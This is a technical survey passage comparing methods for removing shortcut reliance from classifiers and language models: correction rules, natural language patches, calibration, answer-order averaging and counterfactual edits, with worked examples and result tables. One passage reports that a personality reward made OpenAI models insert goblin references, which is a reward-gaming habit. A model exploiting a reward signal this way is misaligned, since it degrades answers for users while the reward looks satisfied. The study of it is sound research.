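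Many rules can pass these thresholds by luck. If the model makes only 40 errors of one kind, a rule needs to correct just two of them, and its confidence is 100% if it introduces no errors. The program therefore searches for rules on 80% of the examples, tests them on the remaining 20%, and discards any with confidence below 70% on that test. Even so, it usually found over 100 times as many rules as three competing methods did. When the original model had seen too little training data, applying all these rules tended to improve it more than the competing methods did. When the data had changed since training, a small decision tree of corrections tended to do better.

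In a simple case, a rule of this form can cancel a shortcut exactly. In the earlier example with paralegals and attorneys, the pronoun "she" multiplied the odds of "paralegal" by 19, which adds log 19 ≈ 2.94 to the log-odds. A rule that subtracts 2.94 whenever a biography contains "she" removes this effect. The model would then give a woman whose biography otherwise favours "attorney" by four to one a 20% probability of being a paralegal, down from 83%. A second rule would add 2.94 for "he".

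However, mining would not find these rules in data like the training data. When a classifier that makes the best possible predictions on such data outputs "paralegal", that label has a probability of at least one half. Any rule that changes a group of these predictions will, on average, spoil at least as many as it corrects, so its confidence will be at most about 50%. The developer therefore needs labelled examples from a setting where the shortcut already fails. Suzuki and colleagues designed a filter for changes in data over time that also fits this situation. It keeps rules with high confidence on new data but less than 50% on the old data.

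To test the filter, researchers changed the mix of labels in ten regions of each dataset. The mined rules matched these regions better than the competing methods did. The program can group similar rules so that people have fewer to read, but a good summary still took up to 100 rules.

All four datasets were tables, with columns such as age and occupation that make convenient conditions. For text, someone has to define the conditions first. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025) analyses related methods that do not need access to the model's weights. It describes designing the conditions as the main human task, while a program learns the rules from data. Conditions could also come from the model itself. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built rules from 16 readable internal variables. The rules reproduced 88.8% of a text classifier's decisions on average,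 but they describe the classifier and do not correct it.

Detecting an error is often easier than knowing the right answer. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) therefore describes a method that learns two rules for each class, one that rejects a prediction and one that assigns a new label. Rejection alone could help with the overlap shortcut in natural language inference. When every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, the right label varies from pair to pair, but a rule could still withhold "entailment" and pass the pair to a person.

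### How natural language patches work

Murty and colleagues wanted rules that people can write in ordinary language and that apply according to meaning. These rules, called patches, take the form "if c, then q". An override patch sets the label, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". A feature-based patch gives a hint, as in "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", and the model still has to predict the label for the whole review.

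Two trained components apply the patch to an input x. The gate g(x, c) estimates the probability that the condition holds. The interpreter I(x, q) predicts the label from the text and the consequence together. The system combines them with the original prediction f(x):

corrected prediction = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x).

Suppose the original model gives the review "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.20 probability of being positive. If the patch about "bomb" has a gate value of 0.95 and an interpreter output of 0.98, the corrected probability is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.94. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", the gate value should be close to zero. With a gate value of 0.02, an interpreter output of 0.90 and an original prediction of 0.10, the result is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.12, close to the original prediction. For an override patch, the interpreter's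 output is the label in the patch.

A developer can collect many patches in a library, but the system applies only the patch with the highest gate value to each input. It therefore cannot combine two patches, such as one stating that caviar is a food and another about how to understand a description of food. The gate also has to check every patch, so running time grows with the size of the library.

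The system used T5-large, a general language model from 2019. Murty and colleagues first trained it on the task, then briefly trained it further on artificial examples made from templates of patches and restaurant reviews. After this second stage, developers can add, edit or delete patches without changing the weights again, as long as the new patches resemble the kinds in the templates.

The model could also learn shortcuts in the second stage. If the patch reads "If food is described as yummy, then food is good", the model can get the label from "yummy" and learn to ignore the patch. Murty and colleagues therefore replaced the informative words with invented ones such as "wug" and "zubin". "Wug" could mean good in one example and bad in the next, so the model had to use the patch to tell which meaning applied.

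The opposite shortcut is to ignore the review and answer "positive" whenever the patch contains "food is good". To prevent this, the consequence was made independent of the label, so the patch alone gave no clue to the answer. The invented words raised accuracy from 55.6% to 70.6% on tests where the model needed the patch to answer correctly.

### What the patches achieved

Murty and colleagues annotated 500 Yelp reviews with separate sentiments for food and service to test whether patches could control the model on real reviews. They then used patches such as "if service is bad, then label is negative". Where food and service differed in sentiment, the share of predictions that matched the patch rose from 52.1% to 79.6%. Where the patch did not apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same. Because the patch itself determined which label counted as right, these figures measure how reliably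 the model followed the patch.

The next table covers tests in which patches had to improve the model's accuracy. The slang control is the 67 sentences that use the slang words in their ordinary sense. In the marriage test, the model reads a text about two people or things and decides whether they are married. These texts come from a different source than the training data. The second row shows results for the model with the extra training but no patches, which separates the effect of the patches from that of the training.

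| Version | Reviews with "star": accuracy | Reviews with slang: accuracy | Slang control: accuracy | Marriage: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.1% | 89.1% | 100% | 65.5 |
| Extra training, no patches | 93.6% | 88.6% | 100% | 61.4 |
| Pattern matching | 92.7% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 61.0 |
| Patch text placed before the input | 90.8% | 85.2% | 70.1% | 65.7 |
| Natural language patches | 94.5% | 93.2% | 100% | 72.9 |

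Patches gave the best result in every column, tying with the unpatched versions on the slang control. The gains on reviews are small, but the original model was already right about nine times in ten. Placing the patch text before the input, without a separate trained gate, did much worse. In controlled tests built with CheckList, a tool for testing a model's behaviour, this method changed more than a third of the sentiment predictions on inputs that did not meet the patch's condition, while the gate changed none.

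### Why most of the marriage patches did harm alone

The marriage test used seven override patches together. When Murty and colleagues tried them one at a time, six of the seven gave a lower F1 than the original model:

| Patch used alone (p1 and p2 are the two people) | Label in the patch | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 and p2 have a son | Married | 66.8 |
| p1 is the widow of p2 | Married | 63.6 |
| p1 and p2 have a daughter | Married | 61.9 |
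| p1 is the son of p2 | Not married | 58.9 |
| p2 is the son of p1 | Not married | 57.5 |
| p1 is the daughter of p2 | Not married | 50.7 |
| p2 is the daughter of p1 | Not married | 49.4 |

Part of the loss came from the extra training, which had already reduced F1 to 61.4. Compared with that figure, the three patches labelled "married" raised F1 and the four labelled "not married" lowered it.

The cause was a badly calibrated gate, meaning its values did not match how often the conditions were true. Suppose the original model reads "Anna and Paul have a daughter", where the two are married, and gives "married" a probability of 0.9. If the gate gives the false condition "Paul is the daughter of Anna" a value of 0.6, the patch for this condition, used alone, reduces the probability to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the prediction becomes wrong.

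Suppose the library also contains the patch "if p1 and p2 have a daughter, then label is positive", and the gate gives its condition a value of 0.8. The system uses only this patch because 0.8 is higher than the other patch's 0.6, and the probability becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. The 0.6 is still wrong, but it no longer affects the result. Murty and colleagues found that the gate often ranked the conditions correctly even when its values were too high. A patch may therefore be harmless in a library that includes its close competitors and harmful without them, which weakens the claim that developers can test and remove rules one by one.

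The gate also made the patches less transparent than they look. When patching changed a prediction, the chosen patch's condition was true of the input in only 42.9% of cases. When the change produced the right answer, the condition was true in 72.3% of cases, so more than a quarter of the improvements had little to do with the patch as written. Anyone can read a patch, but the gate that decides when to apply it is a neural network and can learn shortcuts of its own.

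### Patches compared with further training

Murty and colleagues looked at 10 to 20 of the model's errors per test to write the patches. To compare patching with training on more labelled examples, they trained the original model on 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 examples, repeating each run five times, until it did better than the patched model.

Training took more than 100 examples to match the patches on the reviews with "star" and on the marriage test. On the reviews with slang, 16 examples were enough, but accuracy on the slang control fell considerably as training continued and varied widely between runs. The model had apparently learned that words such as "bomb" are positive, the same mistake as with the text patterns. The patches avoided it because their conditions specify what the word describes.

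The comparison leaves out some drawbacks of patches. Someone first had to write the templates for the second training stage, and Murty and colleagues expected the system to do badly on new types of patches, such as one that requires counting. Even so, labelling 100 examples for every fault takes much more work than writing a few sentences, and the same templates can be used for many patches.

### Rules that language models help to write

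Traditional rule systems fell out of favour partly because people had to write and maintain every rule by hand. Recent systems give much of this work to a language model. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes text patterns from labelled examples, receives a sample of the errors they cause and proposes changes. A program accepts a change only if it does not lower F1 on held-out examples or it improves precision, the share of matches that are right. After learning, the system runs only the patterns.

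Kovács and colleagues tested the system on finding personal information in court decisions. For items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, a single round of rule writing gave an F1 of 74.2. Repeated changes without the acceptance test on held-out examples reduced F1 to 63.2, because the new patterns fitted the errors they came from but not other texts. With the test, repeated changes raised F1 to 83.5.

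When two patterns of equal priority conflict, RuleChef chooses the one with the higher Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of precision that accounts for the number of matches. At the usual 95% level, a pattern that was right in both of its two matches scores 0.34, while one that was right in 95 of 100 scores 0.89. The mined correction rules of Suzuki and colleagues could use the same safeguard, since their confidence figure is the same for two successes out of two as for 200 out of 200.

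People can correct the patterns in plain language. One pattern for quantities also matched case numbers such as "1432/03", and a single sentence of feedback raised the F1 for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. Two further comments on other types of information raised their F1 by 3.4 and 0.6 points. F1 for demographic attributes, which nobody had commented on, fell by 2.7 points. Repeated runs vary by about three points, so this drop could be chance, but the same variation makes it hard to confirm that a change stayed within its intended scope.

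RuleChef's rules answered only 62.5% of questions from bank customers, and 97.6% of those answers were correct. The language model alone answered every question with 98.0% precision. Kovács and colleagues suggest using the rules first and passing the remaining inputs to a model, but this would leave any shortcut in place on those inputs.

Rules written by language models still need review. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a language model writes rules for distinguishing labels that a classifier often confuses. Three of the paper's authors judged 50 of these rules and accepted 87.3% on average, and they recommend expert approval where mistakes would be serious. *GUIDE* (2026) includes a review step that shows each mined rule as an English sentence, which the developer can accept, edit or drop. This step refuses edits that the system could not interpret and can reveal conflicts between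 rules that nobody would notice by reading them separately.

Some evidence also suggests that corrections written as rules carry over to new cases. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections into small programs and stored queries. After it learned from half of a set of clinical trials, its accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. The corrections came from reference answers, and feedback from real experts might be less reliable.

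### Rules that the model itself has to follow

Large language models accept instructions, so a developer can also put a rule in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the gpt-oss-safeguard models take a developer's written policy as input each time they classify a text, so the developer can revise the policy without retraining. Relying on a written policy may reduce accuracy, since *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

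Models do not always follow the rules they are given. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected corrections that users had given to coding agents and tested six models on 29 preferences in new tasks. The models followed 31.6% of the preferences with no rules, 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt and 54.0% with only the relevant ones. Some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then failed to apply it. When a separate checker tested the agent's work against explicit criteria, compliance rose to 70.1%. The preferences concerned working habits rather than learned shortcuts, but the result suggests that rules work better when something outside the model enforces them.

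### Whether a rule leaves the shortcut in place

Critics object that a rule corrects errors without removing the shortcut that causes them. The formula for patches supports this objection, because where the gate is zero, the corrected prediction is exactly f(x), including any part of it that comes from the shortcut. Supporters count the 99.4% of predictions that did not change as a success because the patch did no damage to them, but the patch also did not reduce any reliance on a shortcut in those cases.

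How much this matters depends on how many forms the shortcut takes. A few rules may be enough for a fault that depends on one expression, like the slang use of "bomb", but they will not be enough for gender in biographies, which shows in much more than names and pronouns.

Studies of hiring decisions have tested whether instructions can correct a model's bias. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five language models 60 Japanese CVs, each under male and female names. On a scale from 1 to 10, the same CV scored 0.16 points higher on average with a female name. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced this gap by about 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. They tried only one wording of the instruction, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*,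 tried four and found them similarly weak.

In simple tests by Karvonen and Marks, instructions against bias kept the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates below 2% in four open models. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the difference reached 11% in one model, even with the same instructions. Across all models and settings, racial and gender gaps were as high as 12%. The instructions had therefore suppressed the bias in the simple tests without removing the models' reliance on race and gender.

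These failures do not directly count against rules that a separate program enforces, because such rules work whether or not the model follows them. But a fixed correction to the score, if large enough to cancel an 11% gap, would create a gap in the opposite direction in settings where the model was nearly unbiased. To avoid this, the rule would need conditions for every feature of the setting that affects the bias, and Karvonen and Marks found these effects unpredictable.

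Supporters can reply that a rule is often the only correction available in time. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality, whose reward signal tended to favour answers containing such words. This resembles a shortcut, since the words earned a reward without making the answers better. The company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

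OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It was quick to add, and anyone could read it. It was also easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the goblin references back.

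## The view that predictions should be corrected at the time of use, with the weights left alone

Supporters of correction at the time of use want to adjust every prediction, whereas a rule changes only those that meet its condition. They estimate how much the shortcut adds to the model's output and subtract that amount. They do this either with arithmetic on the output or by running the model on altered versions of the input.

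Supporters of this view argue mainly that people who use a model often lack the access needed to correct its weights. A firm that screens job applications with another company's model, for example, usually has neither the weights nor the training data. Even developers who have both may prefer a correction that they can switch off at any time and that leaves the model unchanged for its other tasks.

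### Subtracting what the shortcut alone would predict

A rule that subtracts 2.94 from the log-odds of "paralegal" whenever a biography contains "she" works because the word is either present or absent. Where a shortcut comes in degrees or combines several features, a second, much simpler model can calculate how much to subtract. Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, tested this on BERT. For natural language inference, their second model predicts the label from three features: how much the words of the two sentences overlap, and whether the hypothesis fits either of two narrower overlap patterns. The corrected score for each label is

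corrected score = main model's output − c × shortcut-only model's output,

where c sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the premise is "The nurse near the singer walked" and the hypothesis is "The singer walked". BERT gives "entailment" a probability of 0.55 and "neutral" 0.40. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so the shortcut-only model gives "entailment" 0.80 and "neutral" 0.10. With c = 0.3, the corrected scores are 0.31 and 0.37, and the prediction changes to the correct label, "neutral".

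The gains on shifted tests were small. Accuracy on HANS rose from 65.6% to 68.1%, and accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. On PAWS, a paraphrase-detection test in which most sentence pairs share nearly all their words, F1 rose from 31.3 to 35.1. Subtraction produced larger gains for some models already trained to resist shortcuts. One of these models improved from 32.7 to 58.5 on PAWS, but the same combination of training and subtraction lowered in-distribution accuracy on a fact-checking task from 86.4% to 80.7%.

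HANS contains pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous run of words from the premise but does not follow from it, as with the nurse and the singer. Even the best combination of training and subtraction got only 19.8% of these right. This may be partly because c is the same for every input, while BERT may rely on overlap more in some sentences than in others.

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues point out that their method works when a third party hosts the main model. Someone still has to name the shortcut features and train the shortcut-only model on labelled examples.

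### Calibration with empty inputs and with batches

Another way to estimate a bias is to run the model on an input with no content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Calibrate Before Use* with GPT-3, an early large language model that could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. In one test on film reviews, reordering four examples could move accuracy from 54% to 93%. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that were common in its training text.

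"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) tested GPT-3 for bias towards particular labels by replacing the review in a sentiment prompt with "N/A". GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, although an input with no content should score 50%. The paper's correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". If a real review scores 60% for "positive", the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the prediction becomes "negative". The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

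"Calibration" here means removing a bias, as when a kitchen scale is set to show zero with nothing on it. In statistics, it means that probabilities match actual frequencies, and the gate for natural language patches was badly calibrated in that sense. A correction can remove a bias without making the probabilities match.

The empty inputs used in contextual calibration work poorly for tasks with two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) observed in *Batch Calibration* that when both texts are "N/A", the model leans towards "entailment" because the texts are identical. The method then treats this overlap shortcut as a general preference for "entailment" and penalises that label on every input. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

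Their alternative is to average the model's log-probability for each label over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and subtract that average from every prediction. This gave 82.5% on QNLI. Over 13 tasks, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for a good estimate. However, the method pushes the predictions towards an even mix of labels, which is a mistake if most inputs in the batch should get the same label.

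Neither method was designed specifically for shortcuts, and neither would remove one, because each applies the same adjustment to every input. A gender shortcut raises the score for "paralegal" in women's biographies but lowers it in men's.

### Averaging over the order of the answers

In multiple-choice questions, the letter or position of an option can be a shortcut feature. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved all the correct answers in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, to the same position. Llama-30B, an open-weight model, answered 53.1% of the questions correctly in the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when they were all at D. Telling another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, that the options had been shuffled did not reduce its bias.

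A more reliable remedy is to ask the question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities for each option's content. Trying every order of n options takes n! calls to the model, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. Rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter takes only n calls.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also developed a cheaper method, PriDe, which assumes that

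P(letter, given the question) ∝ P(preference for the letter) × P(belief in the option's content).

Suppose a model answering a two-option question chooses A with probability 0.80, and with probability 0.60 after the options are swapped. The odds of A are then 4 and 1.5. The model's preference for the letter A multiplies both odds by the same factor, while its preference for the first option's content multiplies the first odds and divides the second by another factor. The letter factor is therefore the geometric mean of the two odds, √(4 × 1.5) = 2.45. Dividing the first odds by this factor gives 4/2.45 = 1.63, so the model's corrected probability for the first option is 0.62.

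PriDe measures this preference on a small sample of questions and divides it out of the answer probabilities for the rest. With four options and a 5% sample, it takes an average of 1.15 calls per question instead of four. Across 20 models, it reduced the bias more than averaging did with the same small number of calls. The estimated preference also transferred fairly well between subjects, though accuracy could fall slightly if the subjects were very different.

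Critics reply that such methods adjust the output and leave the fault in the model. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, compared PriDe with further training that rewards a model for choosing the same answer whatever order the options appear in. On MT-Bench, where the model picks the better of two chatbot answers, Llama-3.1-8B made the same choice in both orders for 25.2% of the pairs. PriDe raised this to 46.2%, and training raised it to 88.0%. The larger Qwen3-32B started at 83.4% and reached 86.1% with PriDe and 91.6% with training. PriDe did harm in one case, lowering Llama's consistency on JudgeBench, another set of comparisons, from 34.8% to 16.2%.

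The comparison is weaker evidence against correction at the time of use than it appears. Llama reached 80.6% on MT-Bench when trained without any reward for consistency, so most of the gain came from training on labelled examples of the task. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also left out the simplest alternative, averaging over both orders of the two answers, which guarantees the same choice whichever answer comes first and requires only one extra call.

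### Reweighting the experts in a mixture

Subtraction and averaging require someone to know what the shortcut is. Honda, Oka and colleagues try to remove this requirement in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*. They give BERT 10 or 15 separate prediction layers, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given input. During training, a penalty encourages the router to send different inputs to different experts, in the hope that the experts will learn to rely on different features.

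The router learns from the training data how much weight to give each expert, so these expert weights may be wrong when the data change. Honda and colleagues therefore replace them at the time of use, either with equal weights or with a cautious rule. The cautious rule takes the lowest probability any expert gives to each label, then picks the label for which this minimum is highest.

Suppose three experts give "entailment" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05. Their average is 0.58, so with equal weights the prediction is "entailment". Under the cautious rule, each label gets the lowest probability any expert gives it, which is 0.05 for "entailment" and 0.10 for "not entailment", so the prediction is "not entailment". A single expert can thus overrule the others if it is more certain than they are.

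The table shows average accuracy over five training runs. QQP is a collection of question pairs for recognising paraphrases, and PAWS is its shifted test.

| Version | MNLI | HANS (shifted) | QQP | PAWS (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% | 55.2% | 91.5% | 36.7% |
| Mixture with the router's weights | 84.4% | 59.4% | 91.4% | 34.9% |
| Mixture with equal weights | 83.0% | 63.6% | 89.1% | 47.0% |
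| Mixture with the cautious rule | 81.0% | 67.2% | 83.8% | 55.7% |

The cautious rule gained the most on shifted tests but lost the most on in-distribution tests, and its results on QQP and PAWS varied by seven to nine points between runs. Ideally, a developer would apply it only when the data have changed. To detect such a change, Honda and colleagues suggest monitoring how similarly the router treats different inputs, which their penalty already measures. This measure clearly signalled the shift from MNLI to HANS, rising from 0.017 to 0.633, but on a fact-checking task it fell when the data shifted.

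The larger drawback is that only the reweighting happens after training. The experts have to be there from the start, so the method can't correct an existing ordinary classifier.

### Averaging over counterfactual edits

Matton and colleagues generalise averaging over answer orders to any shortcut whose possible values are known. Their method, counterfactual test-time augmentation, uses an editor to rewrite the input once for each value of the shortcut feature. If the feature is gender, a biography gets one version about a man and one about a woman, with the same career in both. The method then takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions for each version.

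The classifier still uses gender, but the objection that the shortcut is still in the model has less force if the editor works perfectly. A man's biography and an otherwise identical woman's biography then lead to the same two edits, so they receive the same final prediction if the edits are weighted suitably.

Matton and colleagues start from a causal model to work out which weights are best. The label determines the core content, and the text expresses both the core content and the shortcut feature. The shortcut feature and the label may be correlated, but once the label is fixed, the shortcut feature gives no further information about the core content. When the data change, only the link between the shortcut feature and the label changes.

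Under these assumptions, the ideal prediction is the probability of the label given the core content alone, written f*. Among all predictions whose expected loss stays the same however the link changes, it has the lowest loss. For a given core content and a shortcut value s, Bayes' rule gives

odds(Y = 1, given core content and s) = odds(Y = 1, given core content) × P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0).

The last fraction leaves out the core content because s is independent of it once the label is fixed. Taking logarithms gives the formula from the start of this report, now applied to a single edit:

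log-odds of the prediction for the edit with value s = log-odds of f* + λ(s).

This holds exactly only if the classifier has learned the training distribution perfectly. Each edit then yields the ideal log-odds shifted by a constant, and the size of the shift depends only on the shortcut value. If p_s is the classifier's prediction for the edit with value s, the method returns

corrected prediction = Σ w_s · p_s,

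where the weights w_s add up to 1. The best weight for each value is its probability in the training data given the core content, P(s | core content). The sum then becomes Σ P(s | core content) · P(Y = 1 | core content, s), which is equal to P(Y = 1 | core content), or f*, by the law of total probability.

Suppose again that 95% of paralegals and 5% of attorneys in the training data are women, and that both jobs are equally common. Then λ is log 19 = 2.94 for a woman and −2.94 for a man. If a biography's core content makes "paralegal" 60% likely, the odds are 1.5. The odds become 1.5 × 19 = 28.5 for the woman's version, a probability of 0.97, and 1.5/19 = 0.079 for the man's version, a probability of 0.07.

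Among training biographies with this core content, 59% are about women (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59). Weights of 0.59 and 0.41 give the correct probability of 0.60 (0.59 × 0.966 + 0.41 × 0.073), while equal weights give 0.52.

### Why equal weights keep the ranking but spoil the probabilities

The best weights depend on the training data, which the user usually does not have. Matton and colleagues therefore also study fixed weights, which are the same for every input. With fixed weights, the corrected prediction is

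Σ w_s · σ(log-odds of f* + λ(s)),

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Since σ always rises with its input, every term in the sum rises with f*, and so does the sum. If one biography is more likely than another to be a paralegal's, it also gets a higher corrected score. Fixed weights therefore put all texts in the ideal order.

The scores themselves are wrong, and the classifier now appears much less certain than it should be. In the example with 95% and 5%, a true probability of 0.60 becomes 0.52, and 0.90 becomes 0.66. This does little harm to someone who only wants the 50 most likely paralegals, but matters a lot to someone who sends every prediction below 80% to a person for review.

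Equal weights can also put the dividing line between the labels in the wrong place. The shortcut in Matton and colleagues' maths task is the user's opinion of the solution, which can be "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". In the training data, 95% of the incorrect solutions carried the opinion "incorrect", and 95% of the correct ones were split evenly between the other two opinions. Both "correct" and "unsure" therefore have a λ of 2.94, which makes "unsure" as strong a sign of a correct solution as "correct" is, even though it sounds neutral. Two of the three edits push the score up, and a solution that is only 15% likely to be correct gets a score of 0.52.

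Matton and colleagues estimate better weights for the edits by using the classifier's own language model to assign each edit a probability. If the model has learned the training data well, it should assign a higher probability to "she" than to "he" in a biography that describes a paralegal's work. Each edit's weight is its probability divided by the total for all edits. This gives the best weights if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the edits do not differ in other ways that affect their probability, such as length or fluency.

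The Select-CTTA procedure runs three tests on a batch of unlabelled inputs to decide whether to use these weights. If any test fails, it uses equal weights instead. The first test checks that changing the shortcut feature shifts the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average, since the weights hardly matter otherwise. The second checks that the weights do not regularly put more than 80% on the same edit. The third checks that the weights and the classifier agree, meaning that the model finds "she" more likely in the biographies that look more like a paralegal's.

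### How well the edits worked

Matton and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion weights, from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The fine-tuning data had a 95% association between shortcut feature and label. The test sets, which contained 2,600 maths solutions and 582 biographies, reversed this association. They trained some models to predict the whole text as well as the label, trained others to predict only the label, and left a third group untrained on the task.

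The results are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the model ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. All figures are averages over the six models on the reversed test.

| Method | Maths, whole text | Jobs, whole text | Maths, label only | Jobs, label only | Maths, no training | Jobs, no training |
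|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Batch calibration | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Batch calibration for each shortcut value | 0.436 | 0.550 | 0.430 | 0.613 | 0.489 | 0.564 |
| Contextual calibration for each shortcut value | 0.111 | 0.933 | 0.430 | 0.890 | 0.187 | 0.806 |
| Edit that removes the shortcut feature | 0.659 | 0.919 | 0.662 | 0.942 | 0.619 | 0.785 |
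| Edits with equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Edits with estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 | 0.621 | 0.793 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 | – | – |

For models trained on the whole text, Select-CTTA raised AUROC from 0.062 to 0.725 on maths and from 0.271 to 0.930 on occupations. Fine-tuning on balanced data, which requires labels and access to the model's weights, gave 0.688 and 0.938. Matton and colleagues suggest that the correction beat balanced training on maths because its estimated weights contain a second, indirect prediction of the label, since the language model assigns a higher probability to an opinion that fits the solution.

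The estimated weights were less useful for models trained only on the label, because that training didn't teach them how likely each text was. On occupations, the estimated weights reduced AUROC to 0.814, compared with 0.945 for equal weights. Select-CTTA avoided this by choosing equal weights. It matched balanced training on occupations, but on maths it scored 0.676, compared with 0.791 for balanced training.

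Without training on the task, the models' scores rose from 0.113 to 0.609 on maths, but by only 0.03 on occupations, where they already relied much less on gender. Out-of-Context prompting, a similar earlier method in which the model being corrected writes the edits, scored 0.552 on maths and 0.777 on occupations.

Ordinary batch calibration did not change AUROC, because subtracting the same amount from every score preserves their order. Calibrating men's and women's biographies separately helped the fine-tuned models, but lowered AUROC from 0.762 to 0.564 for the models not trained on the task. In the reversed test, 276 of the 291 men are paralegals, so the men's average score reflects their actual occupations as well as the shortcut, and subtracting it removes both.

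On the occupation task, contextual calibration for each shortcut value slightly beat Select-CTTA for two of the three groups of models, although it measures the effect of gender using only ten short biographies that say nothing about work. However, for models trained on the whole text, its AUROC was 0.933 on the reversed test, 0.886 when gender and occupation were unrelated, and 0.804 when the association was the same as in training, while Select-CTTA scored between 0.921 and 0.930 on all three tests. This pattern suggests that contextual calibration overcorrects, which helps when the association is reversed and hurts otherwise.

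Removing a shortcut lowers performance where the shortcut still works. When the test data had the same association as the training data, the models trained on the whole text scored 0.961 on maths and 0.988 on occupations without correction, compared with 0.725 and 0.921 with it. A user who expects the association to last would do better to leave these models uncorrected. The method also improved results less when the shortcut was weaker. With a 75% association in training, AUROC on the reversed test rose from 0.380 to 0.727 on maths and from 0.878 to 0.957 on occupations.

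A good ranking did not always lead to accurate decisions. For models trained on the whole text, Select-CTTA raised accuracy from 29.2% to 84.8% on occupations, close to the 85.5% from balanced training. On maths it reached only 59.7%, and for models trained only on the label it reached 52.1%, barely better than guessing. The misplaced dividing line probably explains part of this. A user with a few labelled solutions could move the line, but the method is meant for users who have no labels.

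### What the method requires

Correcting a prediction this way requires knowing the shortcut and listing its values. That is easy for gender as recorded in the biographies or for three fixed sentences about a solution. It is harder in real conversations, where users express their opinions in many ways and with different degrees of confidence. Some shortcuts are also hard to edit. To change the word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis, an editor would have to rephrase one of them completely without changing whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

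The editor must also preserve the core content. This was easy in the maths task, because a program swapped or deleted one sentence. For the biographies, Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus make the edits and Claude Sonnet check them, though such checkers also make mistakes. The test included only those biographies of paralegals that Claude Opus could rewrite in every required version, so the results may be too optimistic for texts that are harder to edit.

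Even a perfect editor would not help if the causal model were wrong. The model requires that male and female attorneys in the data have the same kinds of careers on average and differ only in names, pronouns and similar signs. If women more often practise family law, for example, a classifier can infer gender from the core content, and changing the pronouns will not remove that part of the shortcut. Matton and colleagues could rule this out for maths because they had added the opinions themselves.

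Each value of the shortcut requires its own call to the classifier, so maths grading takes three calls instead of one. For models without training on the task, also swapping the answer letters and averaging the results doubled the number of calls. Correcting for several shortcuts at once would multiply the calls, since two genders and three opinions make six versions of each input.

If the formula holds, changing the shortcut value shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every text. A user could then, in theory, save computation by measuring the shift on a small sample and subtracting it from all other predictions, as PriDe does with answer letters. Editing every text is safer if the shift varies, because the averaged prediction is still the same for both versions of a text.

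Editing the biographies also required a model far more capable than the classifiers. Anyone who can send every biography to Claude Opus could ask it for the person's occupation instead. The method makes more sense where a program can make the edits, or where the user has to use a particular classifier.

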